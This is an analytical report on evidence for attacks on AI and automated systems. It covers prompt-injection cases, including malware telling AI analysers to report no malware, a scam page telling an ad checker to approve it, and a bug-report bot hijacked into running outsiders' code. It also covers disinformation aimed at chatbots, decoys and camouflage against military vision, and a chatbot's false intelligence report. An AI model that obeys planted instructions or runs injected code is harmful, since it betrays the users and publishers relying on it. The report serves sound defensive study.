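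The $136 billion measures how far prices had fallen at their lowest point. Most shareholders who waited ten minutes lost nothing, but those who sold near the bottom lost money to the buyers. A program could have avoided acting on the false report by waiting for a second news agency to confirm the explosions, but if the report had been true, its owner would have sold later than everyone else.

### Messages for AI readers

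Language models that analyse malware are a new target for attackers. In June 2025 the security company Check Point described malware containing instructions for any AI model that analysed it to ignore its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point tested the file on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed the instructions. The malware looked unfinished, so its author may have been experimenting.

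In March 2026 Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, described a scam web page with hidden instructions for an AI advertising checker to approve it. Such instructions reveal the author's intention more clearly than a blurred logo usually does. Evidence that they worked would have to show that a checker read the page and approved the advertisement because of them.

At least one attack seems to have succeeded. Cline, an AI tool for programmers, used a language-model bot to sort bug reports, which anyone on the internet could submit. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that instructions in a report's title could make the bot run an outsider's code, which could expose the passwords Cline used to publish its software. In February 2026, days after Khan made the flaw public, somebody used stolen credentials to release an altered version of Cline. About 4,000 people downloaded it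 before the company withdrew it. The altered version installed another AI program without users' permission, which was a nuisance, but it could have done much more harm.

Khan says another person found his test of the technique and used it on Cline. The malware author wanted a wrong verdict from a model that only gave verdicts, while the Cline attacker needed a model that could act, and Cline's bot could do so without a person's approval. Cline could have prevented the attack by denying the bot access to its publishing passwords.

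### The disputed case of the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts in dozens of languages. Because the sites have few human readers, researchers at the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suggested in 2025 that the sites are meant for the programs that collect AI training data and the search tools that chatbots use.

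NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, then tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers, and some cited Pravda sites as sources. NewsGuard sells its ratings to AI developers, so it benefits if developers worry about such false claims.

A later study by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025), reached a much milder conclusion. The researchers questioned four chatbots and found that 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites. Most of the answers that referred to Pravda sites included a warning that the source was unreliable or the claim disputed. The chatbots tended to refer to the network when reputable outlets had hardly covered the subject. The researchers concluded that the chatbots lacked better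 sources, which would explain the references without any manipulation.

The choice of questions explains part of the difference. NewsGuard asked only about falsehoods that the network had already promoted, and some of its questions assumed the falsehood was true or asked the chatbot to write it up. This is a reasonable way to look for failures but a poor way to estimate how often ordinary users would encounter them. Neither study had access to the models' internals to check whether Pravda articles had changed them during training, and a chatbot that cites a page has usually just found it in a search.

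The two explanations are also compatible, because an attacker who knows that few sources cover a subject can fill the gap on purpose. The evidence indicates that chatbots sometimes repeat the network's stories, mainly on obscure subjects. The network's owners plausibly intended this, but that is an inference from how the sites look. A larger effect through training data has been argued for but not yet demonstrated.

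### What the databases count

MITRE runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, illustrated with case studies. Many of these cases involved no criminals. Eykholt and colleagues examined four and found that researchers had carried out three of them, including a team at the security company Kaspersky that attacked its own malware detector. The fourth, the Shanghai fraud, was the only crime. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real-world cases, mostly from ATLAS, and found that the same fraud was the only one in which criminals had used the method for gain.

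Neither sample was random, so these proportions don't apply to the whole catalogue. Raff and colleagues had excluded attacks that relied entirely on human effort, such as the one in 2016 in which Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist posts. That exclusion is reasonable for a paper about adversarial algorithms, but it removes the sort of attack that Apruzzese and colleagues think is most common.

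ATLAS now marks this difference more clearly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 33 case studies in the October 2025 version and introduces three labels for techniques. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" that a real attacker has used it. The first two roughly match the laboratory results and field demonstrations in the five grades used for the netting. The third covers both attempts and successes, so readers still have to check the case study to see whether the attack worked. Cunningham (2026) announced a filter on MITRE's website that sorts techniques by these labels.

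Other publications often omit this distinction. EC-Council, which trains and certifies security staff, counts 57 ATLAS case studies and calls them all "real-world". *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) also describes the ATLAS entries as real-world incidents. It lists 93 threats: 55 from academic papers, 26 from ATLAS and 12 from the AI Incident Database. Most of these come from research, so the total is not a count of attacks.

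The AI Incident Database has a different bias because it collects reports of harm and failure involving AI largely from the news. Most of these reports involve no attacker. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched more than 1,600 reports in August 2022, "evasion" produced two results and "adversarial machine learning" six. The search probably missed some cases because journalists seldom use those terms. Newspapers described the fraud in Shanghai, for instance, as hacking. A database built from news also can't include attacks that victims never disclosed or noticed.

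Surveys can reach some of those. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 people who work with machine learning whether anyone had ever got around their AI systems. Twenty-four, or 17.3 percent, said yes. The researchers then read their descriptions:

| What the person described | Replies |
|---|---|
| An attack on machine learning | 5 |
| Too little to tell | 9 |
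| A data breach | 6 |
| Another security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 |

That reduces the figure to 3.6 percent, and even the five reports are doubtful. Two concerned self-driving vehicles that had misread images, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Another reply described workers at a partner company who stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data because they feared that automation would replace them. If the account is accurate, it is a real case of data poisoning by insiders with a grievance. Another participant saw what looked like poisoning, but the cause was a badly set filter that had let one family of malware dominate the training data.

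The sample came from the researchers' own contacts and from online groups, so the 3.6 percent figure cannot be generalised to industry as a whole. Industry Today's *1/3 of Companies Experienced an AI Security Incident* (2024) reports a much higher figure from a survey by the security company HackerOne, in which a third of IT and security staff said their organisation had had an "AI-related security incident" in the past year. That phrase could include an employee pasting confidential text into a chatbot, and HackerOne, which sells security testing, benefits from a broad definition. Grosse and colleagues' own figure would have been almost five times as high if they had asked only their first question.

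Companies with something to sell also supply individual cases. The ATLAS entry on the invoice fraud came from the security team of Ant Group, the Chinese payments company behind Alipay, which relies on face verification. In December 2025 ATLAS published another case, in which face-swapping software and a fake camera feed defeated an identity check. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the attackers were staff of iProov, a biometrics company, working in a test environment. The demonstration is credible, since criminals in Shanghai had used a similar method seven years earlier. But iProov sells protection against such attacks, and vendors have no similar reason to submit cases in which a cheap fix was enough.

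Unreported attacks, by contrast, make the totals too low. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier reports with newly collected ones and still had only 32 AI security incidents. The reports often left out details of the company and its system, so nobody could work out what the attackers had wanted. Christina Liaghati of MITRE also said in IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* (2024) that the field needed more data on real attacks. MITRE now lets companies exchange anonymised incident reports. Anonymity should persuade more victims to come forward, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check what happened or notice that two reports describe the same attack.

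## Deception and machine error in recent wars

A photograph can show that an army has painted its trucks strangely. It is much harder to find out whether the paint fooled a drone, because usually only the side that flew the drone knows what its software recognised. Outsiders often don't know whether that software was a learned model or an older program that follows fixed rules. Weapons use both, and an enemy can fool either, but the failure of a rule-based program is not evidence about machine learning.

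### Tyres on bombers

In late August 2023 a satellite photographed a Tu-95 bomber with tyres laid over its wings and fuselage at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles (480 km) from Ukraine. Ukrainian drones had attacked the base many times. Tyres later appeared on other types, including the Su-34 strike aircraft, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*.

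The War Zone, a defence news site, argued that the tyres on the bombers' wings were meant to confuse a missile's seeker, the part that finds the target in the last seconds of flight, though some observers thought they were crude armour. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG missiles, which have infrared imaging seekers, and was reportedly using a version of its own Neptune missile with a similar seeker. Such a seeker compares its infrared image with pictures loaded before launch. Suppose it accepts an aircraft as a target only if the match is at least 80 percent. If tyres break up the outline of the wings and reduce the match to 70 percent, the seeker rejects the bomber even in plain view.

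That comparison doesn't require a learned model, so the tyres were probably meant to fool an older kind of automatic system. Tyres can also confuse newer software, according to Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. In a public talk in September 2024, she called tyres on wings a "classic unclassified example" of a change that makes it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane.

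The War Zone took this as official confirmation of its theory, but Moore's quoted remarks were about computer-vision models in general. They included no test results and no claim that any weapon had missed. Her main point was that soldiers should be able to label new pictures and retrain models themselves. If retraining takes six months, she said, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day.

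On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with small drones launched from trucks. Ukraine claimed $7 billion in damage, including about a third of Russia's strategic cruise missile carriers, according to OPB's *Ukraine destroys Russian bombers with shocking barrage of drones* (2025). Russian officials played the damage down, and US officials told Reuters that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. Ukraine's footage showed drones reaching bombers that had tyres on their wings.

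The tyres evidently failed as armour on those aircraft, but the raid is a much weaker test of whether they confuse software. Pilots steered drones by video, and a person can recognise a bomber under a layer of tyres. The security service said that software took over on some drones when they lost their signal, but it did not say how many, or whether the software had to recognise an aircraft or only follow a planned route. Ukraine also chose which footage to release, and had little reason to include a drone that flew past its target. The raid did not use the missiles that the tyres were probably meant to confuse.

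Russia has tried to create false targets as well as hide real ones. It painted outlines of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2 and the outline of a submarine, with a fake raised sail, at a naval base. Neither The War Zone nor the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL mentions a missile striking any of these paintings.

### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, pictures began to circulate of Russian army trucks with bold white patterns over their dark green paint. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs, fairly straight zebra stripes and swirling leaf shapes. Both covered most of the truck, including its wheels.

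At the time, Ukraine was attacking supply routes up to 200 kilometres behind the front. One of its weapons was the American-made Hornet, a polystyrene drone that reportedly costs $6,000. According to RFE/RL, an operator selects an object, which software may have flagged, and the drone dives on it. One person could supervise several drones at once this way.

The stripes make a truck much easier for a person to see, so its crew would have little reason to add them unless they expected the enemy to use software to detect it. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that training teaches a model to associate labels with colours, patterns and textures. For Russian vehicles, these could include green paint and the letter Z. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin described the striped trucks as "out of distribution", meaning unlike the pictures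 used in training. The digit-reading network that found numbers in random noise was also vulnerable to images unlike its training data.

This reasoning is sound, but neither expert reported a test on Ukraine's software, and Newdick wrote that it remained to be seen whether the stripes were effective. RAND's desert trial of printed patches showed that a pattern expected to fool a model may do nothing when a real camera films it from a distance.

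The stripes also matter only if software does the searching. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's Radionavigation Laboratory at UT Austin, states that remote human operators still fly battlefield drones. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises strikes. An operator watching the video would notice a striped truck immediately, but one who supervises five drones and looks at a screen only when the software raises an alert might never see it.

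Another limit, according to Newdick, is that the paint may not affect longer-wavelength infrared cameras, which detect heat. An expert from a London defence institute, quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), said that much would depend on how drones combine ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature.

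Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly. Ukraine would have to retrain its model on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles, and Russia could then change the pattern, forcing Ukraine to retrain it again. How well the trucks are protected depends on how quickly Russia changes patterns and Ukraine updates its model. Suppose Russia introduces a new pattern every 30 days, and each one fools the model until Ukraine installs an update. If an update takes 7 days, the trucks are protected 23 percent of the time. If it takes six months, as in Moore's example, they are always protected.

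That calculation holds only if training on one pattern doesn't help with the next. But developers could generate thousands of random patterns on a computer and train the model on them, so that it learns to rely on a truck's shape. Newdick was unsure how hard it would be to overcome an endless supply of patterns. He also pointed out that developers could train a drone to search for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

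Brave1's spokesman said that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine is "continuously adapting too", but would not give details. Ukraine would say this whether the stripes had worked for a few weeks or not at all. To find out, an investigator would have to compare striped and plain trucks on the same roads over the same period. If drones found 20 of 100 plain trucks and 10 of 100 striped ones, that would suggest the paint halved the risk of being found, unless drivers had used the striped trucks on safer routes. None of these reports includes such figures.

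The monitoring project Krymskyi Veter later reported that Russian forces were increasingly moving supplies towards Crimea in civilian-looking vehicles, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet. This disguise can fool people as well as machines. The change could mean that the stripes had failed, but it also coincided with restrictions on freight traffic after repeated drone attacks.

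Disguising military vehicles as civilian ones is also harder to defeat by retraining. De Cubber said that a model trained to find military buses should not flag school buses. If designers respect that limit, their models can miss army trucks that look civilian, but retraining the models to flag those trucks would endanger real civilian drivers.

### Decoys

Since 2024, Russia has mixed unarmed decoys into its drone attacks on Ukraine. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes two models, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Each carries a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves back towards their source. This gives a small, cheap drone a radar echo much like that of an armed Shahed. According to media reports he cites, decoys have made up half of some swarms.

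According to Maurin, a decoy costs less than $10,000, and a Western interceptor missile costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. If Russia sends 50 decoys at $10,000 each, it spends $500,000. Firing one $500,000 missile at each decoy would cost Ukraine $25 million. Using one Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone that costs $2,500, against each would cost $125,000, which is less than Russia spent. These figures leave out misses and the cost of crews and radars, but they explain why Ukraine developed cheap interceptors.

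Decoys can work even when the defenders know about them. Suppose half the drones in a swarm are armed, and each armed drone would do $1 million of damage. If the crew cannot tell which are armed, each drone carries an expected loss of $500,000, so it makes sense to shoot it down with a $2,500 interceptor. Each decoy shot down still uses up an interceptor and some of the crew's attention.

The effect of decoys on air defence is therefore well supported, but there is little evidence that they fool learned models. The lens changes the radar echo itself, which misleads people and software alike. Maurin, whose company sells decoys and would benefit from a stronger claim, writes that their effect on automated classifiers is his "proposal, not an observed result". He expects a system trained on confirmed examples to recognise a known fake.

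His first-hand example involved deceiving people. In January 2025, at a command post in Pokrovsk, he made a fake radio call pretending to be in a trench when it was unclear which side held it. Two minutes later, a drone filmed two soldiers coming out of a bunker with what looked like a prisoner to check the trench. The command post learned from this that Russians held the position and were listening to its radio.

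As recognition software improves, militaries may need better decoys. David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer be enough. According to The War Zone, he asked how to imitate a real aircraft's signature and the pattern of activity around it. A system that monitors an inflatable jet for several days could flag it as a likely decoy if no fuel truck ever visits it.

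### False positions

Some of the best-documented deceptions in modern war affect devices that contain no AI. A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. A spoofer broadcasts stronger imitation signals, timed so that the receiver calculates the wrong position. Suppose a drone is flying to a fuel depot when spoofing shifts its calculated position 10 kilometres east of the true one. The autopilot steers west to correct the supposed error, and the drone arrives 10 kilometres west of the depot.

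Ukraine's air force regularly reports that Russian drones have disappeared from its radars without being shot down, and it attributes many of these disappearances to electronic warfare. Some of the drones have flown into Belarus. The totals are hard to interpret because a decoy that runs out of fuel also disappears from radar, and the air force has a reason to advertise its successes.

Jamming, which drowns out the satellite signal instead of imitating it, provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told the US Congress in 2024 that a satellite-guided artillery shell hit its targets 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6 percent of the time six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted. This is one witness's account, but the published accounts of the tyres and the stripes contain no comparable figures.

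Ship tracks are easy to fake because ships broadcast their identity and position by radio to avoid collisions, and the messages contain no proof of who sent them. In June 2021, eight months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, tracking websites showed a British destroyer, HMS Defender, and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton reported that webcams showed both ships still in port in Odesa.

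The websites displayed a false track, but there is no public evidence of who created it or whether any armed force acted on it. A person with access to the webcams could disprove the track in minutes. Software that merges thousands of ship broadcasts, such as Palantir's MetaConstellation, would need a second source for each ship to do the same.

### The Chinese ship report

During the war with Iran in spring 2026, a chatbot's error spread through the US military and reached the people planning an operation. The error was the false report, discussed above, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

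Ynetnews gives one of the more detailed summaries of CNN's account:

| Step | What reportedly happened | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intelligence about the ship's manifest originated with Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii | What the manifest listed |
| 2 | An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it | Which chatbot, and what the question was |
| 3 | The chatbot misidentified the cargo | What the cargo was, and which source misled the chatbot, if any |
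| 4 | The analyst used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out | Whether the analyst checked the answer, and whether the report mentioned AI |
| 5 | The military prepared to intercept and board the ship | Who gave the orders |
| 6 | Officials examined the report more closely and halted the operation | What made them look |

According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four people told CNN that the US military had moved to intercept the Chinese ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. One described the report as "entirely false".

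The accounts differ on whether the chatbot or the analyst combined public information with secret signals intelligence. Most say the chatbot did, but in The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst fed it the mixture. This matters because if the chatbot searched public sources by itself, an enemy could try to plant a page for it to find. If the analyst selected the material, a planted page would have to get past the analyst first. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product, but a former official told its reporters that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, as Hindustan Times also reported.

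The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, suggests that the familiar format made the finding look like conventional intelligence. A commander may ask where a chatbot's answer came from, but the same answer in a standard report looks as if an analyst has already checked its source. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has published the report or interviewed the commanders about why they believed it.

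Officials caught the error before any action at sea, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. A human check worked, but it came very late. In one source's opinion, the report "almost started a war." Boarding the ship would have caused a serious dispute with China, but the dispute might have ended with an apology.

Several news organisations published the story within a day, which can make it look better confirmed than it is. Their summaries all depend on CNN's anonymous sources and add no new witnesses. The Straits Times carried a report by the news agency AFP, which asked US Central Command for comment but got no immediate reply. Some retellings also exaggerated details. A headline in TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* describes the "US Army" acting on a report of "nuclear arms",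 whereas CNN's sources described components and a special operations analyst.

Intelligence about Chinese ships has also been wrong without chatbots. In 1993 the United States accused the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. AI may change the speed and number of such claims. One of CNN's sources said that similar chatbot errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, and others said that the government has no single standard for checking AI output. Without a count of the errors or of the reports written with AI, nobody can say whether chatbots make more mistakes than the analysts they assist.

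### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot air defence system shows that a machine's classification errors can kill people even when the machine was not trained on data. Patriot's software classified objects by fixed rules about features such as speed and flight path. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries misidentified and shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot software had displayed the aircraft as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

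The board found several causes. The rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered weapons from around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The crew's training had focused on general threats, not on spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

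On 2 April a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. Between the earlier loss and this one, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked onto it. The strike damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot missile system's performance in a 2005 report. It found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software, and it recommended more operator involvement. The board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. If three of two million such chances went badly wrong, the error rate was about one in 670,000, low enough that the problem could easily escape notice in testing.

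These inquiries had access to the crews, the equipment and the records, so their findings are much firmer than anything known about the Chinese ship. They also place much of the blame on human choices, such as how broadly to set the rules and whether to deploy without working communications.

### From an accident to an attack

The two episodes show that military organisations can act on a machine's false finding even when people have a chance to stop the action. The Patriot crews had about a minute or less to decide, while the officials who planned to board the ship had time to launch aircraft.

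Neither episode shows that an enemy could cause such an error at will. To repeat the Tornado's loss, an enemy would have needed a friendly aircraft to fly the right path towards the right battery with faulty equipment. To repeat the ship report with a planted claim, it would have to get through four stages:

P(operation begins) = P(system reads the claim) × P(analyst asks about it) × P(model accepts it) × P(nobody catches it in time)

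The ship report is evidence mainly about the last factor. The experiments with corrupted datasets are relevant to the third, since research agents repeated false findings at least partly in about 60 percent of runs. There are no published military figures for the first two. If the four probabilities were, for illustration, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, a planted claim would have a 0.0012 probability of leading to an operation, or about one chance in 800. If an enemy planted 100 such claims and each succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one led to an operation would be about 11 percent.

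These numbers are invented, and a real attacker would try to raise them by planting claims about a ship that analysts were already watching. The attacker would also have little control over the result. A state that wanted the US Navy to board a particular ship on a particular day would need far better odds than a state that would accept any damaging mistake.

A publicised accident helps both sides. An enemy learns that a claim about nuclear cargo can get aircraft launched, and American officials learn to ask whether a chatbot wrote the next such report.

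### Who has reason to stay silent

If the stripes work, both sides have reason to keep quiet about it. Ukraine may also keep quiet if they fail, so that Russia goes on wasting effort on them. Russia might even have painted a few trucks and let people photograph them to trick Ukraine into spending weeks retraining its models.

Ukraine releases video of successful strikes and has a reason to present its weapons as effective and under human control, partly to reassure the countries that supply them. Russia plays down its losses. Neither side's figures for damaged aircraft are enough to establish how well a disguise worked, although satellite pictures can show which aircraft burned.

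American accounts may also be unreliable. CNN's sources may have leaked the ship story because they opposed the Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI, in which case they might have chosen the most alarming version. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, but that does not confirm the story. The administration had already contested CNN's war reporting in March, when the White House's *CNN Is Lying to Undermine Operation Epic Fury’s Crushing Success* (2026) rejected a story about planning for the closure of the Strait of Hormuz and quoted senators who disputed CNN's version of a classified briefing. Outsiders could not check either version against the briefing.

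The table applies the five grades of evidence to every wartime case except the two accidents, because the grades describe attacks.

| Case | Is an attempt documented? | Is an effect documented? | System affected or targeted | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres on Russian bombers, from 2023 | Yes, though outsiders have inferred the purpose | No | Probably image-matching seekers, which need no learned model | Documented attempt |
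| Painted outlines of aircraft and a submarine | Yes, with the purpose inferred | No | Probably imaging seekers | Documented attempt |
| Striped Russian trucks, 2026 | Yes, with the purpose inferred | No | Probably learned models, with human operators | Documented attempt |
| Russian decoy drones, from 2024 | Yes | Yes, on the use of interceptors; not on learned models | Radars and air defence crews | Documented effect on air defence; argument for learned models |
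| Spoofed satellite positions in Ukraine | Yes | Yes, though the totals come from one side | Navigation receivers without AI | Documented effect |
| False tracks of NATO warships, 2021 | Yes, by an unknown sender | Only on tracking websites; no known military decision | Ship broadcasts and websites | Documented attempt |
| Chinese ship report, 2026 | No known attacker | Reported by anonymous sources: preparations to board | Language model, then human readers | Accident |
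| Patriot losses, 2003 | No attacker | Yes, through official inquiries: three deaths | Rule-based classification, with human crews | Accident |

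## Scenario studies of attacks on military AI in a crisis

No recorded incident shows what a government would do if it believed an enemy had sabotaged its military AI during a crisis, so researchers have to use invented crises. In a scenario study, they write out a chain of events and ask experts how believable it is. In a wargame, people play the decision-makers, and the organisers tell them what happens next.

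Both methods can reveal a plausible route to war or a gap in planning, such as nobody knowing who may order a suspect system switched off. They can't show how often anything would happen, because the organisers choose the events. If all ten teams retaliate after a scripted act of sabotage, that doesn't show how likely the sabotage was. Strategists still rely on games because there have been no nuclear wars between states to observe, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out.

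A game's rules can also decide its result. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a few games in which AI models played two nuclear-armed states. The models avoided war until the organisers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and then they used nuclear weapons. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of a larger set of games between AI models. Human players create a different problem because they have a strong bias towards taking action.

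### RAND Europe's study for the Foreign Office

*Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a RAND Europe study for the British Foreign Office, considers attacks on AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure. It focuses on strategic stability, which a companion RAND study, *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), defines as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force. For *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, RAND Europe analysed five scenarios chosen to illustrate the range of possible consequences, and drew conclusions about credibility, the balance between attack and defence, non-state attackers, mistaken blame and nuclear command.

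RAND Europe found that Britain's enemies and allies may take its defences less seriously if they think its AI is vulnerable, whether or not it is. A rival might therefore gain by falsely claiming to have a backdoor. Britain would struggle to disprove the claim, since inspection can't rule out every backdoor.

RAND Europe also thinks attacks on AI may shift the military balance towards the attacker. Saltini argues that such attacks need few resources, but that supports RAND Europe's view only if they also do real damage, and the printed patches in the desert trial by Zhang and colleagues did not. The balance probably varies by method, and may favour an attacker who posts false documents more than one who has to hide a moving lorry.

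As the technology spreads, more groups without state backing will be able to attack military AI, so a victim will have more suspects. A state could also pose as one of these groups.

### The Atlantic Council's study with NATO

Kunertova drew assumptions from documents and interviews, tested them at a closed workshop in Washington, and then wrote scenarios. The experts thought the most likely attacks on military AI were blinding sensors, spreading misinformation that confuses algorithms, damaging undersea cables and spying in suppliers' laboratories. Of these, only misinformation would lead a model to a false conclusion. Blinding sensors or damaging cables would deprive it of data, and spying would yield secrets that might help with a later attack.

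In the main exercise, AI-enabled drones attacked the Baltic region in overwhelming numbers. Participants ranked seven responses, ranging from diplomacy to a nuclear weapon designed to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. They tended to put diplomacy and electronic warfare first, followed by conventional strikes, cyberattacks, and lasers or microwaves. They considered the nuclear option the least likely and most escalatory, and agreed that using it over NATO territory would be unacceptable. Kunertova concluded that escalation depends on the target, the physical damage and the casualties, not on whether AI was involved.

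This exercise is weak evidence about attacks on NATO's own AI. The drones did visible damage, so the participants knew somebody had attacked them. If an enemy secretly corrupted a decision-support system, leaders might have no damage or casualties to judge by. The workshop also discussed a decision-support system, but the ranking is based on the drone attack.

Kunertova's scenarios follow from two questions, whether AI gives armies a real advantage and whether it makes their rivals feel more threatened:

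| | AI gives a real advantage | AI gives no decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals feel more threatened | "Brave new world": less likely, most dangerous | "Minority report": hype drives a race for imaginary advantages |
| Rivals feel no more threatened | "Guarded opportunism": most plausible | "AI fatigue": least likely |

These likelihoods are expert judgements without numerical probabilities. In the "guarded opportunism" scenario, ordinary computer security and reliable power supplies keep the risks manageable. In "minority report", leaders overestimate what the other side's AI can do, so they wrongly believe that routine exercises are cover for a surprise attack.

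The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kunertova finds no new kind of vulnerability, but she accepts that successful attacks on systems a military depends on could justify a stronger response than the usual exchange of cyberattacks. RAND Europe's argument also rests on the consequences of an attack rather than on the vulnerability being new. Both warn that a victim may be unable to tell an attack from a malfunction. But RAND Europe wants governments to treat attacks on AI as a threat to strategic stability, whereas Kunertova thinks the most plausible future is largely business as usual.

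### Blaming the wrong cause

Suppose two navies are facing each other in a strait, and a faulty update suddenly makes one side's software lose track of the other's submarines. That side's admiral assumes the rival sabotaged the software to begin an attack, and orders a strike on the rival's jamming units. The rival did nothing to the software, so it sees the strike as unprovoked and fires back.

The staff can also make the opposite mistake. If the rival really has spoofed the sensors, they may blame the new update, reinstall the old version and keep trusting false sensor data.

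The evidence for this chain of events is uneven:

| Step | Best available support |
|---|---|
| A military system gives a false picture at a tense moment | Accidents, including the Patriot losses and the Chinese ship report |
| Investigators can't establish the cause in time | A mathematical proof for a narrow class of models; otherwise expert judgement |
| Leaders settle on the wrong cause | Expert judgement |
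| They respond with force | Wargames, but with players who knew what had happened |
| The rival fights back instead of asking for an explanation | Expert judgement |

Even a fairly good investigation could leave serious doubt about whether a failure was sabotage. Suppose that out of 600 failures, 100 are sabotage and 500 are ordinary faults, and that investigators have a test that detects 80 percent of sabotage but also wrongly flags 10 percent of faults. The test would flag 80 cases of sabotage and 50 faults, so a government that retaliated after every positive test would be retaliating for an accident 38 percent of the time.

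If sabotage were as common as ordinary faults, only 11 percent of the positive tests would be wrong. Leaders may assume sabotage is that common in a crisis, because the rival has more reason to attack. But a crisis also brings heavier use and unfamiliar situations, which could cause more faults. There are no published figures for either rate, so an admiral would have to guess.

The danger is greatest if the damaged system also serves nuclear forces, an overlap RAND Europe calls entanglement. For example, a satellite network might carry both battlefield data and warnings of missile launches. An attacker who corrupts the network to hide a tank column could also disrupt the warnings, and the victim might think a nuclear strike was coming.

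AI that has no connection to nuclear weapons can still affect decisions about them. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that such AI may leave leaders less time to decide, and that a recommendation they can't examine may push them towards acting. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026), Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official, similarly suggests that spoofed data could hurry leaders into a bad decision even if they never hand control to a machine. These are informed opinions about a situation that, as far as the public record shows, has not yet occurred.

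### Games with human players

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president during a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. The organisers varied the weapon's stated accuracy and its crew's level of training, but neither had a detectable effect on the recommendations.

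In the second half of the game, the president had used the weapon regardless of what the team recommended, and it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The teams' responses now depended on whether China seemed to want to escalate. Because every team was told about the misfire and casualties, the game tested neither how people assign blame nor Kunertova's view that damage and casualties drive escalation.

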